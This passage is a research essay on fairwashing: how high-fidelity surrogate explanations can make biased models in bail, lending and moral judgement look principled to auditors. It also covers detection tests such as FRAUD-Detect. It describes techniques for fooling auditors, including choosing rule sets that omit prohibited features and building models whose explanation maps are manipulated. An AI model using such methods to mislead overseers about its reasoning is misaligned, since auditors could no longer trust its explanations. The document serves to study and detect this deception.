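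*Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) also samples models at random from a Rashomon set and finds that a deliberate search can find much fairer models among equally accurate ones. This suggests that a surrogate near the fair end of its range is more likely to come from a search than from luck. But both papers study models that predict real outcomes, so fairness could be distributed differently among surrogates. In 2026, Hinns and colleagues still cited the range measure for assessing the risk of fairwashing, but nobody seems to have directly repeated the 2021 experiments.

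## Explanations that name only acceptable reasons

A surrogate can make a model look good without understating its group gap by attributing the model's decisions to reasons that people accept. List C did this by mentioning informal promises instead of outsiders. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) proved when such explanations exist, wrote a program that produces them, and asked law students whether they would trust the model being explained.

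### Desired and prohibited features

Lakkaraju and Bastani sort a model's possible inputs by how people view them. Desired features are those people expect a good model to use, such as a defendant's record of missing court dates. Prohibited features are those people think it should leave out, such as race. People are indifferent to the rest. An explanation is *acceptable* if it mentions the desired features and none of the prohibited ones. The researchers predict that people will trust a model if its explanation is acceptable and has high enough fidelity.

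By their definition, an explanation is misleading if it leads people to a different conclusion about the model than they would reach by seeing how it actually works. This includes explanations that put people off a model they would otherwise have approved. Fairwashing concerns the opposite case, where an explanation leads people to trust a model they would not trust if they knew how it worked.

The definition depends on the audience's opinions. If people see nothing wrong with using gender, hiding its use doesn't change their conclusion, so it doesn't mislead them in this sense. Similarly, *Explaining Models* (2019) reports that explanations based on how sensitive a verdict is to a feature were the best at exposing that feature's unequal impact, but only for participants who considered it unfair to use the feature.

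### When a misleading explanation exists

The first theorem shows that even perfect fidelity doesn't rule out a misleading explanation. Suppose each case has a desired feature $x_1$ and a prohibited feature $x_2$, which are always equal. Their shared value varies from case to case around zero, following a normal distribution. The model $b$ looks only at the prohibited feature and the surrogate $c$ only at the desired one:

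$$b(x) = \mathbb{I}(x_2 \ge 0), \qquad c(x) = \mathbb{I}(x_1 \ge 0)$$

Because $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal in every case, the surrogate's verdict always matches the model's. The surrogate therefore has a fidelity of 1, even though it omits the only feature the model uses.

Real features are rarely perfect copies of each other. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are still jointly normal but have correlation $\rho$, the two rules disagree on a fraction $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$ of cases, by a standard result.

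| Correlation | Surrogate's fidelity |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 0.99 | 95.5% |
| 0.95 | 89.9% |
| 0.9 | 85.6% |
| 0.5 | 66.7% |

A single substitute therefore has to be almost a duplicate of the prohibited feature. But a surrogate can also combine several weaker substitutes, and the second theorem covers this more general case. Under this theorem, a misleading explanation exists if a new model without the prohibited features can reproduce nearly all of the original model's decisions, and if readable, acceptable rules can describe the new model well. The new model could reproduce those decisions by, for instance, reconstructing the prohibited features from the allowed ones.

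The proof adds up disagreements. Let $c$ be the most faithful surrogate of any kind for the model $b$, and let $\epsilon_R$ be the share of cases on which $b$ disagrees with the closest acceptable model. Let $\epsilon_A$ be the extra disagreement that results from explaining this substitute with acceptable rules rather than with the best rules of any kind. The surrogate $c$ disagrees with the substitute on at most $L(c,b) + \epsilon_R$ of the cases, so the best explanation of the substitute does at least as well. Making that explanation acceptable adds $\epsilon_A$, and applying it to the original model adds another $\epsilon_R$. The resulting acceptable surrogate $c_+$ therefore satisfies

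$$L(c_+, b) \le L(c,b) + 2\epsilon_R + \epsilon_A$$

With $L(c,b)$ at 2% and the other two quantities at 1% each, the total is 5%. An audience that accepts any explanation with 95% fidelity would accept this one.

$\epsilon_R$ can be small for two different reasons. Race might greatly affect a model's decisions and be easy to infer from other features, or the model might use race in a way that rarely changes its decision. The theorem applies to both cases, although far more people have a reason to complain in the first.

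### The bail experiment

To test whether such explanations fool people, Lakkaraju and Bastani used records of about 32,000 defendants whom US state courts released on bail between 1990 and 2009. They counted defendants as risky if they fled or committed a new crime after release. They showed 47 law students the 37 features in the data and asked which ones a bail model should use and which it should leave out. The students clearly favored leaving out race and gender, and the features they most often wanted to include were earlier jail terms and earlier failures to appear in court.

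Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two desired features. It was right about 83.28% of the defendants they had held back for testing. One of its rules labels African American men who don't pay rent as risky. The "black box" was a set of readable rules, so the researchers could show them to some participants and find out whether they would trust the model.

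The explanations came from a modified version of MUSE, an existing program that searches for easy-to-read rules that are faithful to the model. The modified version discards any candidate rule that mentions a prohibited feature and gives a bonus for each desired feature that appears. Unlike LaundryML, it doesn't calculate a gap between groups.

One of the three explanations uses only the desired features. It classifies a defendant as risky if he is currently charged with a felony, has at least one earlier arrest, and has missed a court date before. The real model does not use missed court dates.

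Of the 47 students, 41 took part in the main experiment. Each saw either the model or one explanation, chosen at random, with a warning that the explanations were correlational, not causal. They then said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

| What participants saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
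| The model's own rules | Named | Not named | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with all four features | Named | Named | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of the four | Not named | Not named | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the desired features | Not named | Named | 98.2% | 88% |

The most faithful explanation earned the least trust, so differences in fidelity can't account for the differences in trust. Participants' written reasons also mostly concerned whether race and gender appeared in the explanation.

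Lakkaraju and Bastani say that the misleading explanations were possible because race and gender can be reconstructed from other features. Their figures could also mean that race and gender changed few verdicts, which would be less worrying. They don't report how many defendants' verdicts would change if their race or gender were different. They also don't report how often the model predicts "not risky", its default verdict, so it is unclear how much better 97.3% is than the fidelity of a rule that labels everyone "not risky".

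### How much forty-one students can show

The researchers don't give the group sizes, but the percentages fit 1 of 11, 1 of 10, 7 of 10 and 8 of 9 participants, for a total of 40, one short of 41. If so, 2 of the 21 people who saw race and gender in the rules trusted the model, compared with 15 of the 19 who didn't. Chance alone would produce a difference that large in fewer than 1 in 10,000 experiments, so the small sample is no reason to doubt the main effect.

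The evidence that desired features add further trust is much weaker. Even if they had no effect, a difference at least as large as the one between 88% and 70% would occur about one time in three. The paper's headline claim, that participants were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model after seeing the most flattering explanation, is also fragile. If one more of the eleven people who saw the model had trusted it, the ratio would have been 4.9.

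The study has other limits that a larger sample of the same kind wouldn't remove. The participants were students, and only 16 of the original 47 claimed in-depth knowledge of bail decisions. They had already told the researchers that race and gender should be left out, which may have made them look for those words. They answered one hypothetical question about deployment, with nothing at stake. They saw only the rules, whereas a real auditor could ask how often the model marks Black and white defendants as risky.

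Lakkaraju and Bastani tried something closer to an audit with the six remaining students, who could use MUSE to ask how the model treats defendants of different races and genders. Only one of the six trusted the model. This is encouraging, but the answers mentioned race and gender. A fixed explanation that mentioned them had already put off other participants, so being able to ask questions may have made no difference. With only six people, the true share who would trust the model could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to 64%.

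### Larger and later studies

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested how the stated reasons affected 600 people. Participants read 14 short biographies, each with a model's recommendation, and decided whether the person was a professor or a teacher. One group saw explanations from a model that used job-related words such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". Another saw explanations from a model that used words associated with gender, such as pronouns, "husband" and "wife". The two models made identical recommendations for all 14, so only the highlighted words differed.

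On a five-point scale, participants rated the model's fairness at 3.53 when they saw job-related words and 2.54 when they saw gendered ones. The difference is about one standard deviation and supports the law students' reaction with a far larger sample. But the effect on behaviour was smaller. According to Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas summary, participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation when the explanation highlighted gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani asked only about trust, so their results may overstate how much an explanation changes what people do.

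Participants who distrusted the model rejected more of its correct recommendations as well as more of its incorrect ones, and accuracy stayed between 57% and 60% in all groups. However, the explanations did affect who was harmed by the errors. Without explanations, participants mistook female professors for teachers 19.3 percentage points more often than male professors. Explanations that named gendered words cut this gap to 9.7 points, because participants resisted the stereotype, while explanations that named job-related words widened it. An explanation that names only acceptable reasons can therefore leave a model's biased errors in place, because it gives people no reason to question them.

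Both explanations in that experiment were true of their own models, so nobody was deceived, but in the bail experiment the explanations left out features that the model used. People can also fail to recognize a bad reason when an explanation states it. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023), 350 people judged loan applicants with help from a biased model. Some participants worked with a model that used the applicant's gender, and others with one that used the applicant's university and marked down graduates of women's colleges. In both versions, participants saw the model favour 60% of the men and 40% of the women.

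Explanations that listed gender helped people notice the model's unfairness, but those that listed the university had no significant effect on perceived fairness. One participant explained a prediction of late repayment by saying that the applicant "didn't go to a good college". When the researchers disclosed both the model's bias and which colleges were associated with women, participants who also had explanations rated the model as less fair and favoured more women. A developer may therefore be able to make an explanation look acceptable without falsifying anything if the audience doesn't know what a proxy feature stands for.

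An explanation may hide an unfair model without even claiming that the model uses acceptable features. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) used a model that predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. Some of the 83 participants saw only a candidate's profile, the prediction and a note about who had developed the model. A second group also saw accuracy figures, and a third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's features and profiles of similar candidates. All the information was correct, but none of it showed that race and gender alone determined the prediction.

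Participants who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other groups, and trusted it more than those who saw the least. They also mentioned problems with race or gender less often. No participant fully worked out how the model made its predictions. Grades and class rank probably reassured people simply because they were shown, much as the desired features did in the bail experiment.

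The largest of these studies found smaller effects. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, showed 818 people explanations of a loan model that favoured men. People who understood the model better trusted it slightly less, mainly because they were more likely to notice its bias. When the researchers changed only the display to make the bias less noticeable, trust rose by about 0.19 standard deviations. Making the model itself fairer raised trust by 0.44. Redesigning a chart is a milder change than removing sex from the explanation, so these results are consistent with the much larger effect among the law students, but they suggest that an effect of that size depends on hiding the prohibited feature completely.

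One possible remedy is to show people a measure of the model's bias. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reports a parole exercise with 48 participants. Their decisions were fairer when they saw such a measure than when they decided alone, but only marginally fairer than when they saw balanced recommendations without the measure. The bias figures came from a random number generator and didn't describe a real model. If people respond to such figures, they could presumably also respond to false ones from a dishonest company.

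### What is false if every verdict matches?

Suppose a bank's model refuses everyone born abroad and approves everyone else. In the audit set, every applicant born abroad has less than five years of credit history in the country, and everyone else has more. The surrogate "refuse anyone with less than five years of credit history" then matches every decision the model makes in that set.

A defender of this surrogate could argue that it is not false, because a surrogate describes a model's outputs and this one does so without error. A critic who calls it false must believe there is some further fact about the model's reasons, but the defender could reply that a model has no intentions to ground such a fact.

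The further fact is how the model would decide other cases, which list C also got wrong. The bank's model would refuse a woman born abroad who has ten years of credit history, but the surrogate would approve her. A refused applicant born abroad who is told that her credit history is too short may spend five years building one and then be refused again.

The bail explanations fail the same test. Suppose a defendant charged with a felony has one earlier arrest and one missed court date. If we erase the missed date from his record, the rule that made him risky in the flattering explanation no longer applies, but the model's verdict can't change. If we change the race of an African American man who doesn't pay rent, one of the model's rules no longer applies to him, but the explanation's verdict stays the same.

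Correlations between features change in real populations too, so the problem isn't limited to imaginary people. As the bank's foreign-born applicants stay in the country, their credit histories grow, and the surrogate disagrees with the model more often even though the model hasn't changed. The law students had to say whether they would deploy the bail model on future defendants, and an explanation that matches past verdicts is not enough to answer that.

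*Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (2020) builds this concern into the definition of a good explanation. It considers shifts that add a fixed amount to some features in every case, and looks for the explanation that holds up best across a set of such shifts. In the example from the first theorem, raising every $x_1$ by one standard deviation while leaving $x_2$ alone makes the surrogate wrong whenever the original $x_1$ was between −1 and 0, which is 34% of cases. An explanation that named $x_2$ would still match every verdict.

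The objection does hold, however, when two features can never vary independently, because then it doesn't matter which one an explanation names. An explanation in degrees Fahrenheit of a model that uses degrees Celsius isn't false, because no possible case would show a difference. But people with the same credit history can have different birthplaces, and people of different races can miss the same number of court dates.

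Cases that are possible but far from anything in the data are harder to judge. If a prohibited feature and a permitted one were identical throughout training, the model's reliance on one rather than the other may be an accident of the training method, and its predictions where they differ may be arbitrary. A few unusual test cases are then not enough to show that the prohibited feature is the model's "real reason", but it would still be a mistake to promise that the model ignores it.

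Like list C, the surrogate reproduces the model's group gap exactly, so applicants born abroad can use it to show that the bank refused all of them.

Even a true reason wouldn't show whether the bank treats applicants fairly. Suppose the model used only credit history and had no access to birthplace. The surrogate would then be correct however the inputs changed, but the bank would still have refused every applicant born abroad. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that leaving out sensitive information is neither necessary nor sufficient for fair outcomes.

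## What extracted rules can show about a model's moral judgement

Rules about harm, consent and broken promises may reassure an auditor that a moral classifier judges acts on principle. The findings about loans and bail suggest an argument against this conclusion:

1. A moral classifier's verdicts on a finite number of cases fit several short rule sets about equally well.
2. These rule sets attribute different reasons to the classifier.
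3. A minimum fidelity can't choose among them.
4. Whoever does choose tends to favour the set that looks principled.

So a principled-looking rule set is weak evidence of principled judgement.

An example with invented figures shows what "weak" means here. Suppose the auditor initially gives the classifier a 50% chance of being principled, and assumes that every principled classifier would yield a principled-looking rule set. If only 20% of unprincipled classifiers would also yield one, seeing such a set raises the probability to 83%. If a developer can find one for 80% of unprincipled classifiers, the probability rises only to 56%. Nobody has measured how many unprincipled classifiers would yield such a set. The four premises are reasons to think the percentage is high, but each is open to an objection.

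### How many rule sets fit

The work that comes closest to testing the first premise, that several rule sets fit, uses preference data, in which people mark the better of two chatbot answers. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) turns these choices into a "constitution", a short list of written principles such as preferring the more polite answer. A language model proposes principles that could explain individual choices, and the program merges near-duplicates and keeps the principles that best predict the choices. A language model then applies the whole list to pairs of answers. The goal is to find the list of at most $n$ principles that agrees most often with the original choices, which is the same as finding the surrogate with the highest fidelity under a limit on length.

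Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that several constitutions may explain the data equally well, and that malicious people could pick one that supports a discriminatory claim. Their software displays a warning whenever it generates a constitution. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, add that different ways of finding principles can produce constitutions that predict the choices equally well but differ substantially in content. They compared the contents only qualitatively, though, and their constitutions predicted about 65% of new choices, where guessing would get 50%. Many different constitutions can predict choices that poorly, so there may be much less choice among surrogates with a fidelity of 95%.

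The auditor can also narrow the choice by picking better cases. Suppose the rules may use ten yes-or-no features, and each rule set permits an act based on one condition, or on two conditions on different features joined by "and" or "or". A condition requires a feature to be present or absent, so there are 20 possible conditions. This gives 20 rule sets with one condition, 180 with "and" and 180 with "or", for a total of 380. For any act the auditor describes, exactly 190 of these permit it, so the classifier's first verdict eliminates half. If every later case could split the remaining candidates as evenly, nine verdicts in total would be enough to find the right one, since $2^9 = 512$. A thousand routine cases might eliminate fewer candidates, because many repeat the same combinations of features.

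This works only if the classifier follows one of the 380 rule sets exactly. A classifier trained on many people's judgements probably follows none of them, so each rule set will mispredict some of its verdicts and the auditor will again be comparing imperfect candidates. She also needs the right features. If the classifier is harsher on people who speak a certain dialect but nobody has listed dialect as a feature, none of the candidates will mention it and she will have no reason to vary it.

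Moral cases are also harder than loan applications to vary one fact at a time, although this can be done with short texts. For *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) wrote pairs of phrases that differ by only a few words, such as comforting or mocking a crying child at a playground. Five annotators rated 242 pairs without knowing what each was meant to test. At least four annotators saw the intended kind of difference in 227 pairs. In the other 15, a second standard seemed as relevant as the intended one. In a whole paragraph, a single change can easily affect several morally relevant facts. Better cases therefore help a great deal, but mainly when an auditor already suspects that the model relies on a particular reason, such as whether the victim of a broken promise is an outsider.

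### What the faithful rule sets share

Two rule sets that fit equally well may differ only in how detailed they are. In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) asked 101 people whether they would blame, support or stay neutral towards the person in short scenarios. The study used 300 scenarios, 50 for each of six kinds of act. A program called COMETH groups the scenarios for each act into "moral contexts" according to how people's answers were distributed. A language model then lists features that set the contexts apart, such as explicit consent in cases of euthanasia. The researchers compared these contexts with those from k-means, a standard method for grouping data. In the table, "match" is the share of scenarios whose most common answer fits their context.

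| Act | Contexts, k-means | Match | Contexts, COMETH | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euthanasia | 2 | 94% | 4 | 90% |
| Killing to protect | 4 | 78% | 5 | 94% |
| Lying for self-interest | 3 | 92% | 5 | 92% |
| Lying to support someone | 3 | 96% | 6 | 78% |
| Stealing | 2 | 84% | 6 | 86% |
| Illegal protest | 2 | 96% | 6 | 98% |

Both methods average a 90% match, so we can't tell from that alone whether people distinguish two kinds of theft or six. Morlat and colleagues prefer COMETH because its groups vary less from run to run, and because k-means often groups acts that 40% of people condemn with acts that 80% condemn. Neither reason involves making people's judgements look good. Both accounts can also be true, since six contexts can be a finer division of the same judgements. The differences that matter to an auditor are sharper, such as when one rule set mentions outsiders and another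 mentions only informal promises.

Even when faithful rule sets conflict in this way, she can learn from what they all have in common. Every list in the promise-breaking example excuses a breach that averts serious harm. To check whether a faithful list needs to mention harm, she can look for the most faithful list that doesn't. If its fidelity is below her minimum, every acceptable list has to mention harm. Results on ordinary text classifiers suggest that a model's verdicts limit which features faithful rules can use. When Gao and colleagues chose sixteen internal variables at random instead of the ones that best separated the classifier's outputs, the fidelity of their rules typically fell by about 20 percentage points.

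This check is better at finding faults than at ruling them out. If no list can reach the minimum fidelity without mentioning nationality, the classifier almost certainly relies on nationality or on something closely tied to it. But if faithful lists can leave nationality out, a proxy feature may be standing in for it, or nationality may affect too few verdicts to change overall fidelity much. The good reasons all the lists share may come mainly from easy cases, which any sensible classifier would get right.

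Explanations that use the same words can also give different reasons. Clifford and colleagues combined the same principles in two ways. One method gave a language model the full constitution and asked it to choose an answer, and the other took a majority vote among the principles. The two methods chose the same answer only 73% of the time, which rose to 78% after the researchers filtered and rewrote the principles. When two different language models both rated a principle as relevant, they agreed on which answer it favoured 73% of the time, compared with about 81% for repeated judgements by the same model. The fidelity of a moral rule that mentions "serious harm" likewise depends partly on who applies it, because someone has to decide which harms are serious.

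### Why higher fidelity doesn't settle the matter

Setting a minimum fidelity excludes some rule sets, but it can't show which of the remaining ones gives the model's real reasons. Raising the minimum may not help, because fidelity can improve without the stated reasons getting any closer to the real ones. Gao and colleagues trained a small text model to supply the values of their rules' variables, so that the rules could run without the original classifier. When they trained it only to reproduce those values, the rules matched 91.1% of the classifier's decisions. When they also trained it to match the decisions themselves, fidelity rose to 93.3%, but the gain didn't come from reproducing the variables more accurately.

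A further problem with written moral principles is that a language model applying them may rely on its own moral judgement. Findeis and colleagues found that a language model with no constitution already agreed well with ordinary human preferences, and adding one made little difference. When they reversed all the preferences, GPT-4o's agreement was 27% without a constitution and 66% with one. The constitution's effect was visible only when it required choices that the model wouldn't have made anyway. Suppose someone explains a moral classifier with the rule "treat people with respect", and a language model applies this rule with a fidelity of 95%. Nearly all of that fidelity may come from the language model's own judgement, so a fidelity test is least informative about the principles that sound best, which the model may already follow without being told.

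### Evidence from inside the model

An auditor with access to the classifier's internals might be able to choose between equally faithful explanations. Liga and colleagues looked for the parts that produce moral verdicts in 14 open language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They had the models complete prompts such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground is morally". They recorded the output of one attention head (a component that brings in information from earlier words) while the model processed the morally better version of a phrase. They then copied that output into the run on the worse version and measured how much the answer changed. In each model, they picked the ten heads that this procedure most strongly associated with moral prompts.

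These heads matter for moral verdicts. On 400 scenarios from a standard ethics benchmark, removing them took away 37–39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts, compared with 1–3% for ten heads chosen at random. But they aren't specific to morality, and the models use the same heads to judge cruelty to a child and rudeness to a host. Liga and colleagues also tested them on pairs that differed in prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence, and the heads' share of the total effect was the same as for moral pairs (ratio 1.00, confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). When the prompt didn't contain the word "morally", their share was also the same for events that were good or bad for someone but didn't involve judging anyone's conduct.

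They also searched for "features", patterns in a model's internal state that a separately trained network picks out. Many features seemed to distinguish moral prompts from neutral ones, but most of these were responding to the word "morally". In one small model, replacing "morally" with "typically" at the end of the moral prompts reduced the average activation of 91 such features from 0.150 to 0.007. Without that control, an auditor who found these features might mistake a response to one word for evidence that moral considerations drive the classifier's verdicts.

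The models represent which standard a pair involves. After a few examples, each model correctly named the standard (moral, prudential and so on) for 81–92% of the pairs. In seven of the eight models tested, removing the relevant direction from the internal state weakened moral verdicts by 2–11%. But none of these experiments tested whether a verdict depended on harm or on who was harmed. To test this, an auditor would have to repeat the experiments with pairs that differ only in those respects.

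Studies that only observe a model rule out fewer explanations. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) used a tool that lists a model's active neurons with automatically generated descriptions. About 5% of the listed neurons had descriptions related to ethics. The highest-ranked of these was typically third on the list for trolley problems (which ask whether to sacrifice one person to save five) and ninth for other moral questions. The pattern could reflect the wording of the prompts, sensible attention to the subject matter, simple counting of people or learned caution, and the researchers state that their design can't distinguish between these explanations. They also warn that ethics could play a large role even though few of the listed neurons relate to it, and that a highly ranked neuron may not influence the answer.

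The model's own account of its reasoning doesn't point to a single principle either. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had models reason about moral questions in four steps, and another language model scored how much each step drew on each of five ethical theories. The leading theory changed between consecutive steps 55–58% of the time. An auditor looking for support for a particular rule set could probably find a step consistent with it.

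Internal evidence can still hold information that behaviour lacks. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) trained several decision-making policies on the same expert data and verified that they behaved identically, so they differed only internally. But a developer may have shaped the internal evidence an auditor finds. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) proved that, for any classifier, a developer can build another that behaves the same on the data but produces arbitrarily different explanation maps (charts of which parts of the input mattered). It also proposed modified explanation methods that are much harder to manipulate.

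Variable names can mislead without any manipulation. Gao and colleagues extracted variables labelled with ordinary words, but the labels refer to events inside the classifier and needn't have their usual meanings. In one example, the variables "worse" and "amazing" were both active for a text that contained neither word. A rule with a variable named "harm" would look principled to most readers, whatever the variable tracked.

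### Charity towards a classifier

The premise that people favour principled-looking rule sets has some indirect support. Hinns and colleagues point out that people who provide explanations can exploit the variety among possible explanations when their interests differ from the recipients'. A company that sells a moral classifier profits if customers trust it, and the bail study found that people trust a model more when the reasons given for its decisions seem acceptable. But nobody seems to have measured how often people choose the most principled-looking of several faithful rule sets.

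Researchers with nothing to sell often publish unflattering results. In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) trained a small neural network on answers to the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. The network predicted 77% of the choices in scenarios it hadn't seen. They estimated how much having each type of character in a group changed the network's preference for saving that group. A pregnant woman raised it by 12 percentage points and a child's stroller by 11, while a criminal lowered it by 10 and a homeless person by 4. The researchers called these patterns biases and looked for where in the network they arose. Findeis and colleagues likewise reported that a principle favouring overly long answers predicted 57% of people's choices in two of their datasets. So the premise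 is more plausible for people who benefit from a good impression, or who expect to find good judgement, than for researchers in general.

A defender of the principled-looking set of rules might reply that we always interpret moral agents charitably. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that we can't understand what someone says unless we assume that most of their beliefs are true. If a friend lends money to one neighbour and refuses another, we look for a decent reason before we suspect prejudice. On this view, an auditor who prefers "a breach is permissible if it averts serious harm" to a rule that singles out outsiders is only interpreting the classifier as she would a person.

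Davidson's principle doesn't support this, because it concerns what makes someone intelligible, and a prejudiced person can be intelligible. A rule that excuses broken promises to outsiders is as easy to understand as one that doesn't. We are also charitable towards friends because we have known them for years and can ask them what happened. The auditor is still trying to find out whether the classifier deserves such trust, so assuming that it does would defeat the purpose of the audit.

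Charity can still help an auditor understand what a classifier's labels mean. If a classifier labels both murder and queue-jumping "wrong", she can reasonably assume that the label covers everything from crimes to bad manners. Systematic suspicion would be no better than charity for choosing rules. An auditor who always picked the faithful rule set that looked least principled would condemn principled classifiers as readily as a charitable auditor would clear unprincipled ones.

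### Exceptions that no rule covers

One assumption in the argument so far is that good moral judgement would fit some set of rules. In "Virtue and Reason" (1979), the philosopher John McDowell argued that it wouldn't. He drew on Aristotle's remark that generalisations about how to act hold only for the most part. McDowell thought that however carefully someone wrote down what virtue requires, there would be cases where applying the rules mechanically would seem wrong even to that person. The view that no set of rules can fully capture moral competence is known as uncodifiability. Philosophers who ground morality in general principles reject it.

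If McDowell is right, even an excellent moral classifier will disagree with any set of rules in some cases, and those disagreements may be its best judgements. Suppose two classifiers each judge 1,000 lies, and the rule "a lie is wrong unless it protects someone from harm" matches each of them on 950. In the other 50 cases, the first classifier excuses lies about surprise parties and comforting lies told at a deathbed, while the second excuses lies that employers tell their staff. The rule is an equally faithful surrogate for both classifiers. Dismissing the remaining 5% as noise would hide the first classifier's good judgement and the second's partiality.

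A perfect match wouldn't be reassuring either. If a three-line rule determined all of a classifier's verdicts, the classifier would lack the competence that McDowell describes. But a perfect match on an audit set doesn't prove that the classifier lacks it, because a long enough rule set can fit any finite number of consistent verdicts. McDowell claims that no such rule set will keep working as new cases arrive.

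The Moral Machine network has many unexplained exceptions of this kind. Goel and colleagues derived a weight for each type of character from the network's own choices, then added up the weights in each group. Choosing the group with the higher total matched the network's decision in 92.1% of 350,000 test scenarios. Always choosing the more common side would have matched 77.7%, so the weights close about 65% of the gap between that trivial surrogate and a perfect match. In the remaining scenarios, nearly 28,000 of them, the network's decision differed from the one based on the weights. These differences might reflect sensible judgements about combinations of people or quirks of a small network, and Goel and colleagues don't say which.

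The paper also doesn't discuss whether other weights or rules would match the network equally well. The researchers trained four versions of the network, with accuracies between 76.5% and 77.5%, and analysed only one in detail. The other three could have learned to weigh people differently.

One result from Huang and colleagues fits McDowell's view. They tested six OpenAI models on 100 moral scenarios. The models gave the benchmark's answer 60.8% of the time when they reasoned step by step and could use any ethical theory, but 53.4% of the time when they had to stick to one. However, the score may have fallen only because the instruction was awkward, and a rule set that combined several theories might have done better. The experiment is therefore evidence against relying on one theory, which is a much weaker claim than McDowell's.

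McDowell thought that someone who shares a virtuous person's outlook can see why the exceptions belong together, even though no rule captures them. This suggests that an auditor should read the exceptions one by one and ask whether each makes sense. This takes good moral judgement, and an auditor who shares the classifier's bias may think its worst decisions are wise.

### What carries over from the fairness experiments

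A limited search found no study in which anyone fairwashed a moral classifier, so only argument supports extending the idea from loans and bail to moral judgement. The 2019 definition of fairwashing by Aïvodji and colleagues would cover such a case.

Much of LaundryML would carry over to moral judgement. Once someone has marked each described act for features such as harm or consent, the same search can find rule sets that fit the model's verdicts. Proxy features also work the same way. If the audit compares the same acts with different victims, the group gap is still a useful measure, and the earlier limits on how much of it a surrogate can hide still apply.

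The main difficulty is deciding what the search should reward. LaundryML can push a group gap towards zero because the gap is a number, but moral soundness has no agreed numerical measure. A moral version would have to replace the gap with some measure of how bad a rule set looks, here called "badness":

$$(1-\beta)\cdot\text{disagreement} + \beta\cdot\text{badness} + \lambda K$$

Badness could be the share of rules that mention a prohibited reason, such as nationality. This resembles how Lakkaraju and Bastani produced their bail explanations, so their experiment would be the easiest of the fairness experiments to adapt. But whether a feature is morally relevant often depends on the case. Most people think parents may favour their own children when buying presents but not when marking exams, so "the person is a relative" is a suspect reason only in the second case.

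Badness could also be defined as a low average rating from readers who judge how principled each rule set seems, but the results would then depend on the readers. In the study by Huang and colleagues, a language model scored, from 0 to 1, whether each change of ethical theory during a model's reasoning was justified. One of the models, Llama-3.3-70B, averaged 0.19. But the 17.7% of its answers that never changed theory automatically scored 1, so the answers with changes must have averaged about 0.02. Human annotators who reviewed a sample of changes called them logically justified in 94.4% of their judgements. A developer who could choose the raters could make the same rule set look principled or arbitrary.

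The mathematical limits on deception apply only to quantities calculated from the verdicts, such as the group gap, and not to the reasons stated in a rule set. Moral verdicts also lack the recorded outcomes found in credit and bail data, such as whether a borrower repaid, so an auditor can compare them only with other people's judgements.

Researchers could test the extension directly. *Pando* (2026) trains language models to make decisions according to known decision trees that use up to four of ten named fields, so researchers can check whether an interpretability method finds the fields that matter. For a moral version, they could train a classifier to excuse wrongs against outsiders, extract many faithful rule sets from it, and ask readers which looks most principled. Repeating this with many such classifiers would show how often the set readers choose does not mention outsiders, a percentage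 that is currently a guess.

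## Tests that tell a fairwashed surrogate from an honest one

An auditor who receives a rule list rarely sees the lists the developer rejected, but the selection may have left traces in the one she gets. FRAUD-Detect, the test that Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues built on their theorem about the shortfall, checks for one such trace. A surrogate can show a smaller gap than the model only if it refuses some people in the favoured group whom the model approves, or approves some people in the other group whom the model refuses. Searching for a small gap therefore tends to make the surrogate's errors differ between the groups.

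### How FRAUD-Detect works

The auditor needs the audit set, with each person's group and the model's decision, which the complainants can supply themselves. She also has to be able to run the surrogate, but she needs no access to the model. She then proceeds as follows:

1. Run the surrogate on every case in the audit set.
2. For each group, work out the surrogate's true-positive rate $T$ and false-positive rate $F$, again treating the model's verdicts as the right answers.
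3. Measure how far the two groups' rates diverge.
4. Flag the surrogate if the divergence is above a chosen threshold.

The third step uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. With subscripts 0 and 1 for the two groups, it comes to

$$D = T_0\ln\frac{T_0}{T_1} + (1-T_0)\ln\frac{1-T_0}{1-T_1} + F_0\ln\frac{F_0}{F_1} + (1-F_0)\ln\frac{1-F_0}{1-F_1}$$

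The first two terms compare the groups on the cases the model approves, and the last two on the cases it refuses. $D$ is zero if both rates are the same across the groups. A term whose first factor is zero counts as zero.

Here are the results for the three lists from the promise-breaking example, with insiders as group 0.

| List | Agreement, insiders | Agreement, outsiders | T and F, insiders | T and F, outsiders | D |
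|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (harm) | 100% | 70% | 1 and 0 | 0.57 and 0 | 0.56 |
| B (harm or outsider) | 100% | 70% | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | infinite |
| C (harm or informal) | 100% | 100% | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 |

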